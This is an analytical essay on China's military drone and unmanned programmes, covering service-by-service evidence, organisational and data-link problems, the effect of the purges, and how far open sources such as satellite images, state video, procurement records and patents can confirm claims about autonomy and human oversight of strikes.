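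State television showed a more mature system on 4 August 2026, in the last episode of the documentary series *Zhisheng* ("Victory"). It combined the WZ-7 and WZ-10, which are fast, high-flying reconnaissance drones, with the GJ-3A, an armed drone making its first public appearance. GJ stands for the Chinese for "attack", and WZ for "unmanned reconnaissance". In the episode, two aircraft go to a forward position, then return to base while a GJ-3A takes over the tracking. Wang Yanan, who edits a Beijing aviation magazine, told Liang that the GJ-3A probably weighs more than six tonnes at take-off, carries over two tonnes and can attack other aircraft as well as ground targets. These are his estimates, not published specifications.

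Handing over the tracking makes sense because even large drones spend much of their time in transit. Wood and Kite give the WZ-7 ten hours' endurance and a top speed of 750 kilometres an hour. A patrol 1,000 kilometres from base would require at least 2 hours 40 minutes of travel, leaving at most 7 hours 20 minutes on station. A continuous watch would take several aircraft and a crew schedule, so the force needs an established routine as well as the drones.

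Sources disagree about which part of the PLA owns the WZ-7. Wood and Kite say it appears to be affiliated with the "Aerospace Support Force", presumably meaning the Aerospace Force, but they cite testimony from 2017, seven years before the PLA set up that arm. The 2026 state media documentary shows the WZ-7 as an air force drone, which is better evidence. Japan's defence ministry has reported WZ-7s flying near Japanese islands since January 2023, so the aircraft is in use.

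The documentary's narrator said that unmanned warfare was gradually moving to the forefront of the combat system, but the footage describes a more traditional role for drones. They gather intelligence for the Rocket Force, extend what the navy can see and help the army aim its long-range weapons. In the same series, the air force showed an "intelligent strike planning system", which has no vehicle of its own. According to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), it helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets and allocate resources. Wang Yanan told Liang that AI could now produce optimal plans in seconds or tens of seconds. He offered no test results, and a plan that seems optimal may be based on wrong information about the enemy.

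### The army

The army's unmanned equipment is smaller, cheaper and closer to what Russia and Ukraine use. Wood and Kite describe ground troops using the Mavic 3T, a commercial quadcopter with a thermal camera, to find a target and pass its position to another Mavic carrying explosives. The Mavic 3T can also guide the CH-901, a one-way attack drone. In April 2025 state television showed army units flying what appeared to be explosive-carrying first-person-view drones into targets. Artillery brigades use larger drones to find targets and correct their fire.

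In one training mission, the army used a drone to relay data between helicopters. The helicopters flew low to stay below radar coverage, where hills and the horizon can block their radios and view. The drone flew above them and passed on the target's position, and they completed the attack. People flew the helicopters and fired the weapons, but the attack depended on the drone, which could stay where a crewed aircraft would have been exposed.

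On 31 July 2026, state television aired footage of an army KVD002 armed drone carrying out live-fire strikes on a moving vessel off southeast China. This matters more for a war over Taiwan than another strike on a parked lorry would, because army drones that can hit moving ships could help guard the flanks of a landing fleet, a job that once belonged almost entirely to the navy and air force. However, a practice target doesn't shoot back or jam the drone.

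The most detailed published trial with mixed forces is still the 82nd Group Army brigade's work with crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Long, Yin and Sun claim that the brigade's reconnaissance and strike abilities improved markedly, but they give no before-and-after figures. The group army is based near Beijing under the Central Theater Command, so its troops would probably not be the first ashore in Taiwan. The brigade is therefore a sensible place to experiment, but its results are a poor guide to what the amphibious brigades opposite Taiwan can do.

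"Steppe Partner-2026", an exercise with Mongolia, took the same approach outside the brigade's training ground, and soldiers had to react to a live opponent trying to spoil their plan. In August, a video in China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers training with robot dogs and drones labeled in the caption as "macro drones", presumably a slip for "micro". The caption doesn't include the unit's name, so the robots could belong to one experimental company or to many.

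Norinco, a state arms company that supplies the army, often advertises more advanced systems than the army uses in its exercises. According to Reuters, in February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, using software from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A company launch is weaker evidence than a military parade because the PLA may never buy the product.

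### The navy and the Rocket Force

The navy's most ambitious unmanned equipment has had the least public testing. Nobody outside China knows how far the underwater vehicles shown at the parade can travel or how they would receive orders deep underwater. The *Sichuan*, a new amphibious assault ship with a catapult that could launch fixed-wing drones, began sea trials in November 2025. Wood and Kite already describe the GJ-11 as carrier-based. Flying drones from a ship is harder than displaying them on land because the crew must recover, refuel and rearm them on a moving deck alongside helicopters.

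CNA reported in September 2025 that the PLA had used reconnaissance swarms in amphibious landing exercises. It also reported that in the summer of 2025 the PLA had tested, and apparently fielded, some of the world's most advanced unmanned systems, including swarm technology for aircraft and boats, though the fielding is unconfirmed. CNA also mentions tests of drone formations against targets "suspiciously shaped like Taiwan". This may refer partly to the simulated blockade by Chen Huijie and colleagues, which can help planners choose a force but does not give the navy any practice.

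The Rocket Force has the clearest case of a drone assigned to a named unit. The TB-001, a twin-engined drone that can scout and carry weapons, reportedly belongs to a drone regiment under Base 61, one of the missile force's main commands. Wood and Kite take this from a 2022 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute. The regiment's role is to find targets for missiles and check the damage afterwards. A TB-001 also took part in the 2024 "Joint Sword" exercise around Taiwan, alongside crewed fighters and a radar plane, though its role there is unclear from the reports.

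The table gives the strongest public evidence for the main items, leaving aside company advertising.

| Equipment | Service | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 with J-20 and J-16D | Air force | Displayed flying together in an official film; no unit named |
| GJ-3A | Air force | Displayed at work in television footage; no unit named |
| WZ-7 | Air force | In operational use near Japan |
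| Drones built to accompany fighters | Air force | Displayed in the 2025 parade |
| KVD002 | Army | Exercised in live-fire strikes on a moving vessel |
| Mine-clearing vehicles and scout drones with assault vehicles | Army | Exercised by an unidentified brigade of the 82nd Group Army |
| Robot dogs | Army | Exercised; no unit named |
| Mixed crewed and uncrewed groups | Army | Exercised with Mongolian troops |
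| Large underwater vehicles | Navy | Displayed in the 2025 parade |
| TB-001 | Rocket Force | Reportedly assigned to a Base 61 drone regiment |

### Progress since April 2025

Teaming between drones and crewed aircraft has advanced most since Chen and Stewart wrote. The air force now shows a stealth drone flying with fighters, and the army practises several arrangements of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The air combat itself may still be "rudimentary", because no published footage shows a drone and a fighter dividing up targets under attack. Progress on swarms is less clear, because the PLA was already using them in exercises by April 2025. Wood and Kite describe several other designs as still prototypes, including the FH-97, which could carry air-to-air missiles, and the MD-22, a drone meant to reach seven times the speed of sound.

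Outside experts differ on how quickly such designs will become usable forces. Narang (2025), in *Chinese Military Drones and Appreciated Employment in Western Theatre Command*, writes that China has achieved a "multi-dimensional breakthrough" that includes cheap mass-produced drones and dominance of the supply chain. Caroline Tirk and Eli Tirk of the China Aerospace Studies Institute are more cautious. In a passage FlightGlobal quotes, they warn against assuming that integration and readiness are keeping pace with technical innovation. These judgements are compatible, since China can lead the world in making drones while its brigades are still learning to use them together.

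The US Department of Defense's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), came out in December 2025, but its chapter on Chinese capabilities covers 2024. It says that the PLA has tried to quickly incorporate lessons from Ukraine about autonomous platforms into its force structure and training. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites the same report as saying that the PLA trains drones and other systems alongside human operators. This supports the view that the army's mixed exercises are part of a wider programme, but it does not show how many units have changed.

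Most of the PLA's unmanned equipment still supports other forces. Wood and Kite believe that the PLA wants unmanned systems to become "potentially decisive and dominant platforms", yet four of the five jobs they list for its drones today are support: reconnaissance, communications, help with information operations, and logistics. The fifth, precision strike, is the only one that could make drones the main force. The Rocket Force regiment exists to help missiles hit their targets, and its drones would still have a supporting role even if the PLA bought many more of them.

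### No separate unmanned force

The PLA has no separate service or arm for unmanned systems. Its drones and robots belong to units of the existing services, and theater commanders would combine them in wartime. Ukraine, by contrast, made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024, with their own commander. Ordinary Ukrainian brigades kept their drone units, so the new branch could concentrate on specialised regiments, training and spreading methods that worked.

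Russia announced its own unmanned systems troops in November 2025. It had already built up Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends teams to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. Russian infantry and artillery units still fly their own drones. Both countries thus combine a specialised force with drones spread across the army, which is less radical than the phrase "separate service" suggests.

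Both governments also created these forces during a war in which soldiers and volunteers were inventing new methods faster than headquarters could track them. A central organisation could collect the best methods, buy suitable equipment and teach other units. The PLA has central planners and a huge drone industry, but it has no current combat experience to collect, and copying Russia's organisation would not provide it.

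A Chinese unmanned arm would defend its own budget, run its own schools and let drone specialists become generals without first commanding tanks or flying fighters. It could also require common data links. But a robot dog and a large underwater vehicle need very different operators, repairs and tactics, and an infantry company needs its drones nearby. The Information Support Force already exists to run shared networks, so the PLA could have it enforce common links without setting up another headquarters.

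If China created a separate arm for unmanned forces, as Russia has, that arm would not necessarily take the lead role. The present arrangement also allows unmanned units to take on the main strike task within the existing services.

### Equipment that cannot share data

Chinese military writers are often more specific about the PLA's problems than foreign critics. Zhang Xicheng, who complained in an article of 25 November 2026 that data does not flow, urges the PLA to clear the blockages between sensing, command and strike. Wang Jun and Yan call for common datalink standards to address the same problem. Long, Yin and Sun blame an older habit of developing individual elements, platforms and units instead of planning a whole system.

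That habit becomes more expensive as the number of types grows. If the PLA operated 20 types of unmanned system, each with its own data format, engineers would need 190 translators to connect every pair directly. With one common format they would need 20, one for each type, and a new type of drone would need one more instead of 20 more. The common format is plainly better for the PLA as a whole, but each service has to pay to change equipment that already works for its own purposes.

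The PLA says it has part of the remedy and cites the shared intelligence picture on the assault ship *Hainan*. Wang Yanan told Liang in August 2026 that all intelligence now enters an open information system, which would solve much of the problem if it were true across the force. Three months later, PLA Daily was still printing Zhang's complaint. Zhang's account deserves more trust on this point because he was urging his own side to improve, while Wang was explaining a propaganda film to a newspaper with many foreign readers. They could both be right if the new system works in selected units but most others do not have it yet.

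### Jamming

Even compatible equipment is of little use when an enemy jams the signal. The PLA's proposed remedies include drones that navigate by camera or terrain and swarms that divide work over short-range links, but published accounts rarely include tests against a capable jammer. The US Department of Defense says the PLA is also learning from Ukraine about the value of distributed satellite communications. If hundreds of small satellites share the traffic, an enemy cannot cut off a force's communications by disabling one or two of them. China is building two large satellite constellations, Guowang and Qianfan.

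An enemy can still jam a drone's satellite receiver from nearby, however many satellites there are. Russia and Ukraine found a simpler solution for small drones by connecting them to their pilots with a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cables are typically 10 to 20 kilometres long, though some are longer. Such drones could help troops who had already landed in Taiwan, but the cables could not reach across the strait.

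Zhang recommends harder training against a real opponent. This is sound advice for jamming, because a unit that trains with perfect links learns to depend on them. But realistic jamming makes drones crash, which costs money, and a commander may not want to be embarrassed in front of a television crew.

### People and old habits

Zhang considers people's thinking a bigger obstacle than hardware. For example, a brigade commander with the old habits Zhang criticises might send out a scout drone as he once sent a patrol, wait for its report and then issue orders through every level, so the unit would gain little speed. Zhang wants commanders to learn how data and algorithms affect decisions, and he wants all training, not just occasional demonstrations, to include manned-unmanned teamwork and data support.

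He also wants more people who understand algorithms and are expert in tactics. Few people have both skills, and those who do can often earn more in industry. The PLA's conscripts serve for two years, so a unit may lose a drone operator soon after he becomes good at the job. Long-serving sergeants are a better answer, but they take years to develop. Wood and Kite urge the US Army to deal with its own shortage of expert drone operators, planners and trainers.

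The PLA calls the wider problem "peace disease", meaning the bad habits an army picks up when it has not fought for a long time. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines the PLA's readiness for battle, drawing partly on firsthand accounts from military operators in countries including Australia, India, Japan and the Philippines who had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. These operators can judge how well a Chinese crew handles its ship or aircraft, but they see less of how a headquarters would run a swarm.

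Unmanned forces may reduce one effect of inexperience, because a pilot sitting safely elsewhere has no reason to turn a drone back out of fear. But they make the lack of practice in adapting to an enemy a bigger problem. In Ukraine, drone units change their tactics and software as the enemy adapts, sometimes within weeks. The PLA can study those changes, but its opposing force in training cannot reproduce an enemy who keeps inventing new ones. Wang Bing's exercise in Mongolia and Zhang's call for confrontational training are attempts to get closer to that experience without a war.

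### The purges

Xi's purges have removed many of the people who would normally settle disputes between the services. Of the six generals who sat under Xi on the CMC formed in 2022, the defence minister Li Shangfu was removed first, in 2023. Miao Hua, who ran political work, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman, had been removed by October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department. Zhang had published his commentary urging the PLA to build advanced combat power faster two months earlier.

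The purges also reached the commands that would use unmanned forces around Taiwan. In October 2025 the Party expelled officers including Lin Xiangyang, who had led the Eastern Theater Command, and Wang Houbin, who had led the Rocket Force. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists widespread removals of generals and admirals among the Pentagon report's main disclosures, and notes that some had not been public before. The Pentagon report came out before Zhang Youxia and Liu fell, so it understates the disruption.

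Procurement is one of the main targets of the purges. Li Shangfu ran the CMC's Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022, and Zhang Youxia ran it before him. In July 2023 the department invited reports of corruption in its purchasing dating back to October 2017. The official justification is that the purges will give the PLA less corrupt officers and better weapons. This is plausible, since an official who takes a bribe to approve a poor radio can endanger every drone that uses it. But investigations can also make honest officials afraid to sign contracts for new kinds of equipment, which include most unmanned systems.

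The flow of new drones has not visibly slowed. State television showed the GJ-3A and the KVD002's strikes after Zhang Youxia's fall, although both programmes must have begun years earlier. The purges are more likely to have damaged joint command. If the air force and navy each prefer their own data link, someone senior has to overrule one of them, and the Joint Staff Department would usually help prepare that decision. A newly promoted commander who has watched his predecessors disappear may prefer to wait for instructions, a habit PLA Daily wants commanders to lose. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, can pursue bribery in a drone contract, but he has never had to decide which service should give up its data link.

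## How far can the claims be checked from open sources?

When Chinese state television shows a drone swarm destroying a vehicle, a viewer may conclude that the system exists, that it is in service, that it works with other forces, that it acts autonomously, and that people oversee it under set rules. These are five separate claims, and they get harder to check in roughly that order. For example, inspecting a drone can confirm that it exists but can't show who has to agree before it fires.

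The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of open evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | It exists | It is in service | It works with other forces | It acts autonomously | People oversee it under set rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Strong for large aircraft | Strong if repeated at a working base | A hint | Nothing | Nothing |
| State video | Strong, apart from mock-ups and animation | Weak without a named unit | Moderate if both types appear in action | Weak | Weak |
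| Procurement notices | Weak for requests, moderate for awards | Weak | Weak | Shows what the PLA wants | Weak, unless a notice specifies an approval step |
| Patents | Weak | Nothing | Weak | Shows a possible method | Shows a possible design |
| Technical papers | Moderate if they report flight tests | Nothing | Weak | Moderate, under the stated conditions | Shows a possible design |
| Social media | Moderate | Moderate if someone names a unit | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
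| Recovered hardware | Conclusive | Strong if it comes from combat | Moderate, from its radios | Strong if experts can read the software | That machine's settings on that day |

Recovered hardware is the only strong entry in the last two columns, and outsiders almost never get any from the PLA.

### Hardware and units

Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, calls the Zhuhai airshow the only regular event where the public can closely observe China's military hardware, particularly export models. For the show that opened on 7 December 2026, a state-owned manufacturer promised full-scale operational examples of two large drones, the CH-7 and the CH-9. Visitors can photograph the engine intakes, estimate the wingspan and look for weapon bays. An upgraded version of Hongshan, a mission management system, was due at the same show. According to Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made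 autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, Hongshan can connect different types of unmanned platform and use AI algorithms to complete several tasks. This claim is harder for visitors to check because it concerns software, and they see only what the manufacturer puts on the screen.

Close-up pictures sometimes show that an aircraft is a mock-up, or at least give reason to suspect it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes the new drones in the September 2025 parade. The two largest had such realistic nozzles, access panels, landing gear and sensors that they were either prototypes or very elaborate mock-ups. The smaller ones had less detail. All of them bore serial numbers associated with a drone brigade at Hotan air base in Xinjiang, and Janes also noticed that the numbers on four of the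 aircraft resembled the brigade's. Serial numbers are evidence that an aircraft has been assigned to a unit, but they are easy to paint on a mock-up, and the brigade might still be waiting for the aircraft. Satellite images of the same types at Hotan over several months would be stronger evidence.

Even satellite images can leave a weapon's status uncertain. The Defense Post looked at images of the GJ-11 at Shigatse, along with official footage, and concluded only that the drone was at least in advanced testing and possibly in limited service.

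Large aircraft are also easier to see in satellite images. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so an army quadcopter would fill only one or two pixels. Outsiders can follow a handful of stealth drones fairly well but miss thousands of small ones, the kind that did most of the damage in Ukraine.

Analysts could learn far more from wreckage. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian project, War&Sanctions, examined Russian V2U drones and found that most of the main components came from China, including the engine, the satellite navigation module and the solid-state drive. The base of the modem was also Chinese, despite its Russian markings. A drive that survives a crash may still hold the software and the images that the drone uses to recognise targets. Nobody has had the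 chance to examine wreckage from the PLA's newest drones, because the PLA has not used them in a war. Exported Chinese drones have come down in Libya and Yemen, but an export model may run different software from the version China keeps.

### Two drones beside a J-20

Eli Tirk's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* (China Aerospace Studies Institute, June 2026) shows how much a researcher can learn from little evidence. The brigade flies J-20 stealth fighters from Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. A college's online post reported a test of J-20s with drones, based on a claim by a maintainer affiliated with the brigade. He said his unit had supported the validation of new combat methods, including "coordinated penetration operations", in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together to get through defended airspace.

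Tirk then looked for drones at the base. A satellite image from 9 October 2024 showed two CH-4s, propeller-driven drones that can scout and carry weapons, beside a J-20. No other image of Wuhu from 2022 to 2024 showed any drones. Tirk inferred that the brigade had probably taken part in such a trial, and that combat units had begun helping to validate these tactics as early as 2024.

The inference is reasonable because the two pieces of evidence come from separate sources. Even a college that exaggerated the work of someone it was proud of could not have put two drones on a military apron. The images without drones also support the inference, because they show that CH-4s were not normally at Wuhu, so the two must have been brought there for a reason. If CH-4s had been based there, seeing two would not have been evidence of a test. They may have come more than once, since the images could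 easily miss a short visit. If a usable image were available every 15 days, a three-day visit would have only a one-in-five chance of appearing in one.

Tirk leaves several other explanations open. Operators on the ground may have controlled the drones, as they normally do with a CH-4, while a J-20 pilot coordinated with them by radio. The two types of aircraft would still have worked together, but the pilot would not have been directing the drones. Most Chinese concepts for such formations call for the pilot to direct them.

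The CH-4 may also have been a stand-in for the drone that the air force means to use. This is plausible because the CH-4 is not stealthy and flies at roughly 200 kilometres an hour, far below the speed at which a J-20 would enter defended airspace. A brigade could still use it to rehearse who talks to whom and when before it had a GJ-11. If the CH-4 was a stand-in, the trial would be good evidence of the PLA's intentions but not of what its fighters and drones could do together in 2024.

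The last possibility is propaganda. A college's post would be an odd place for a campaign to impress foreigners, since the air force could use television. But the PLA knows that commercial satellites pass over its bases, and it could stage what they photograph. A maintainer may also exaggerate a modest experiment without orders.

Tirk's "likely" therefore seems fair for the claim that the brigade tried something with drones. Outsiders don't know who controlled the drones, what they did in the air or whether they were the CH-4s in the picture, and the evidence has no bearing on autonomy. The word "validation" doesn't show whether the trial succeeded, since a unit can test a method thoroughly and find that it fails.

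Better pictures have not resolved the main doubt about who or what controls the drone. Thirteen months after the image of Wuhu, the air force released film of a J-20 flying with a GJ-11. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the drone flew itself until the J-20's pilot took over or whether someone on the ground was controlling it.

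### One person and 96 drones

The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, makes a drone swarm system called Atlas. On 25 March 2026, state television broadcast what it called the first demonstration of the whole process. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the English version, lists the shots: drones leaving a launch vehicle, an operator at work, screens, a drone closing on a target, the strike, more drones flying, and an animation. The accompanying text describes the system picking out the command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range. One launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, and a single operator can control up to 96.

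The film is good evidence that the launcher and the drones exist and that at least one drone hit a target. It is much weaker evidence for the figure of 96. Launching 48 drones at three-second intervals takes 2 minutes 21 seconds, but the English clip lasts 1 minute 19 seconds, so it cannot show even one vehicle's full launch without cuts. The shot list does not include a count of the drones in the air.

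It is also unclear whether a person approved the attack. Zhang Wei, a CETC engineer, says that the swarm has identified the command vehicle by itself and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." He could have meant that somebody had approved the strike, or he could have been describing the next stage of an automatic sequence. According to the text, the system identified the vehicle before launching the drones that attacked it. If so, people could have loaded the vehicle's position beforehand, although the view from the drone suggests that a camera guided the final approach.

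In the broadcaster's Chinese text, Zhang Wei says "the goal is" (目标是) for drones to understand one another's intentions, so that they know how to complete the task together even with no signal at all. He also looks forward to many types of machine, in the air, on land and on water, acting together with nobody controlling them. Foreign accounts often say that the swarm can already finish its task without a signal. However, the same Chinese text compares the current system's operator to a person holding nearly a hundred kites by one string, which suggests that the drones still depend on a link to the operator.

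Foreign accounts made CETC's claims about Atlas sound stronger. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes the line about operating without a signal but omits "the goal is", presenting it as something the engineers claim their drones can already do. He thinks that similar claims from Chinese civilian firms lend it some credibility. OECD's *China Demonstrates Autonomous AI Drone Swarm for Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls Atlas an autonomous swarm without mentioning that the targets were staged. ISW called Atlas the PLA's system, but the broadcaster's text names CETC and no military unit. These errors are small, but a reader of all three accounts could conclude that the PLA operates a swarm that needs no human contact, which CETC did not claim in the film.

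The number of drones per operator is a poor measure of autonomy. In one British Army trial, an operator controlled four drones by manually giving each its task, while another system let one operator send six on autonomous missions. Tempest Droneworx, an American drone software company, notes that in entertainment swarms, software programs each drone's mission beforehand. One person can therefore fly hundreds of drones in a light show even though none of them operates autonomously.

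State television had made a bigger claim in January, when it showed a soldier controlling 200 drones. DroneXL (2026) explained that the soldier sets objectives and monitors the swarm while algorithms handle the flight paths and assign tasks. Nobody could fly 200 drones by hand if the automation failed. According to DroneXL, the demonstration almost certainly took place in clear skies with coordinates mapped in advance. That is a guess, but the broadcast did not show the swarm coping with anything unexpected, which could have ruled it out.

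### A test that would tell

Finishing a task without a signal does not prove autonomy, because a drone on a pre-programmed route does exactly that. The basic Shahed needs no instructions after launch. Moving the target does not prove autonomy either, because a hidden pilot could follow it. Outside observers would have to do both at once. Suppose they could cut the operator's link and rearrange CETC's three targets after the drones had taken off:

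| What the observers do | Pre-programmed drones | Drones steered by people | Drones that decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link only | Hit the command vehicle | Fail | Hit the command vehicle |
| Rearrange the targets only | Hit the old position | Hit the command vehicle | Hit the command vehicle |
| Cut the link, then rearrange the targets | Hit the old position | Fail | Hit the command vehicle |

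Only the last row distinguishes autonomy from both alternatives. One success would be weak evidence, because a drone choosing at random among three targets would hit the right vehicle a third of the time. Luck alone would produce five successes in a row in only one in 243 series of five, provided the observers shuffled the vehicles at random before each attempt. They would also need to record radio traffic throughout, in case a second link was still working.

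This would show that a drone can choose a target by itself. To test whether the drones cooperate, the observers could disable the one about to attack and see whether another took over. They could also remove the command vehicle to test whether the drones hold off when their target is absent. A drone that hit one of the other two vehicles would fail this test, which matters more to civilian drivers than the televised one.

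CETC's own research institute shares some of these doubts. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) describes an article in which the institute warned that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute claims that swarms of identical drones can now recover on their own from losses, broken communications and interference. For the simplest kind of swarm, this is close to the no-signal claim. But the institute lists resistance to jamming as an unsolved research problem, concedes that mixed swarms struggle where the enemy blocks signals, and asks for more testing in realistic drills. Liang gives no test results.

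### Tenders, awards and patents

Public records exist for some of the PLA's purchases, and they are better evidence of how it spends its money than articles or films are. The largest recent studies of these records come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The paper concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and finds the PLA experimenting in every domain. The PLA wanted software to fuse data from many sensors, help officers choose targets, and track ships and submarines. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which looks more like prototyping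 than equipping a force.

One request, for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles (320 kilometres), resembles the Atlas claim. It is better evidence than the film that the PLA itself wants one system to direct a very large group of aircraft. But Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the requests they studied led to workable products that the PLA adopted, and they had no information on how well any of the systems performed. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later research, so their study can't be used to estimate how many unmanned systems the PLA is buying.

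A contract award is one step closer to delivery. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and found 1,560 winners. CETC was one of the three state-owned companies that won the most. Of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. An award of that size would pay for a software project or a trial batch of small drones, but not for a fleet of GJ-11s.

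McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that the sample also lacks classified contracts and some notices from early 2023. For May to December, the months they could compare, the number of awards rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. They report this as a 16 per cent increase, but it is 20 per cent. The count covers only published notices, so it could have risen because the PLA bought more AI or because it published a larger share of its purchases.

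Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in an October 2025 article (carried in full by Taipei Times, 2025), but could not establish whether all the products described in them existed. Two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that would recognise and track targets, or fly in formation, with little human intervention. A dozen tenders mentioned DeepSeek's AI models, and Beihang University had filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions when countering small, slow, low-flying aircraft. In November 2024 the PLA had asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them.

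Inventors can patent an idea without having made it work, and university researchers face little more pressure to prove their claims in public. A group at Xi'an Technological University announced that its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and said a conventional planning team would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The human team would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. Planning teams don't work that way, so the group probably compared its software with something other than ordinary staff work.

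### Why nobody outside can see an approval

A strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. A drone attack on a radar would leave the same nose-camera film, crater and wreckage whether an officer studied the picture and pressed a key, or the software went ahead when a countdown ended while the officer was on the telephone.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 came close to this. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, Ukrainian operators steered the drones remotely, but software took over if the signal lagged or failed. The software had been trained on images of bombers to identify where to strike them. Satellite pictures later showed burnt aircraft, but not whether a person or the software had guided each strike. The extent of the damage was also uncertain, even though satellites could photograph it. Ukraine claimed to have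 hit 41 aircraft, while cautious counts confirmed at least a dozen destroyed.

Software makes the problem worse because a unit can use it to change the rules for human approval overnight. The unit could require approval for every strike in peacetime, then switch the requirement off when jamming begins, without changing the drone's appearance. Inspectors can count missiles to check a nuclear missile treaty, but here they would have to check a software setting repeatedly, since it could change after each inspection.

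Outsiders can sometimes show that nobody approved a strike individually. At 30 seconds a target, one operator needs 48 minutes to approve 96 attacks, so a swarm that hit 96 targets in five minutes cannot have had one operator reviewing each target for that long. A strike that goes ahead under jamming strong enough to cut every link also had no approval at that moment, although a commander may have authorised it in advance. Outsiders cannot confirm human approval from a slow attack with a good link, because such an attack is compatible with careful review, approval without scrutiny, or no approval step at all.

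The public usually learns how people and automatic weapons share decisions when something goes wrong. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, and British and American inquiries revealed how heavily the crews relied on their software. The PLA rarely publishes accident investigations, and it has no public rule on autonomy against which to judge their findings. A public rule would not be enough either, because even the Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons does not show who approved a particular American strike.

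### Interested parties and vanishing sources

Chinese state television may exaggerate to impress citizens and worry opponents, and CETC may do so to win orders. Admissions of weakness deserve more trust, but they can also serve the interests of the people making them. CETC's institute complains of redundant projects and asks for unified standards, which would suit a large state company facing hundreds of small rivals. Officers who write that their units lack data links may be right, but they may also be seeking funding for them.

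Foreign analysts also have incentives to portray the PLA as threatening, because doing so helps to justify defence budgets, sell weapons and get think tanks quoted. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), which supports the policy in its title, uses the same procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues treat cautiously. Its argument may well be correct, since the notices do show the PLA asking for advanced American-designed chips. But evidence of what the PLA wants is more useful in that debate than evidence of failed projects, which rarely leave a public notice. Conversely, an analyst who has argued for years that the PLA is rigid and inexperienced may be slow to notice when a unit gets something right.

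Letting other people check the sources is the usual remedy for bias, but this is getting harder. When CSET studied Chinese military AI contracts in 2021, it put its raw data on a public website. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer accessible online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive. They invite readers to contact them with questions, but this is a poor substitute for reading the notices. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from its dissertations and conference papers. PLA newspapers have stopped printing even the cover numbers of units. Future researchers may be unable to repeat Tirk's search if colleges stop disclosing their connections with the air force.

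### What would settle each claim

To confirm that a system exists, independent experts would need to examine it closely or recover its wreckage. Visitors saw the Atlas launch vehicle at Zhuhai in November 2024, which comes close to this standard. Seeing the drones fly there would have been stronger evidence.

Outsiders would want a year of satellite images showing a system at a named unit's base to establish that it is in service. They would also want signs of routine use, such as new shelters, regular flights and a contract for spare parts. Satellites miss small drones, so the best substitutes for images are large purchase contracts and reports of many ordinary brigades training their own pilots.

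Observers could settle whether drones work with other forces by recording a joint exercise without cuts. At Wuhu, the decisive evidence would have been a J-20 pilot changing a drone's task in flight, with radio recordings to show that the order came from the cockpit and not the ground.

To check a claim that a drone is autonomous, testers would have to cut its communications link and rearrange the targets, and repeat the test often enough to rule out luck. A manufacturer might agree to a version of this test for an important export customer, who could publish the results. The other option would be to recover software from a captured drone, which experts would have to run to learn how it behaves.

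Outsiders could check claims about human oversight only if the PLA published its rules and let inspectors compare them with the software that units use. The PLA would also have to keep tamper-proof records of what the operator saw, when the operator approved the strike, and whether a recall would have reached the drone. No major military gives foreigners that kind of access. Until one does, the most likely sources of evidence about operator approval are a leaked manual, a defector, or an accident too public to hide.
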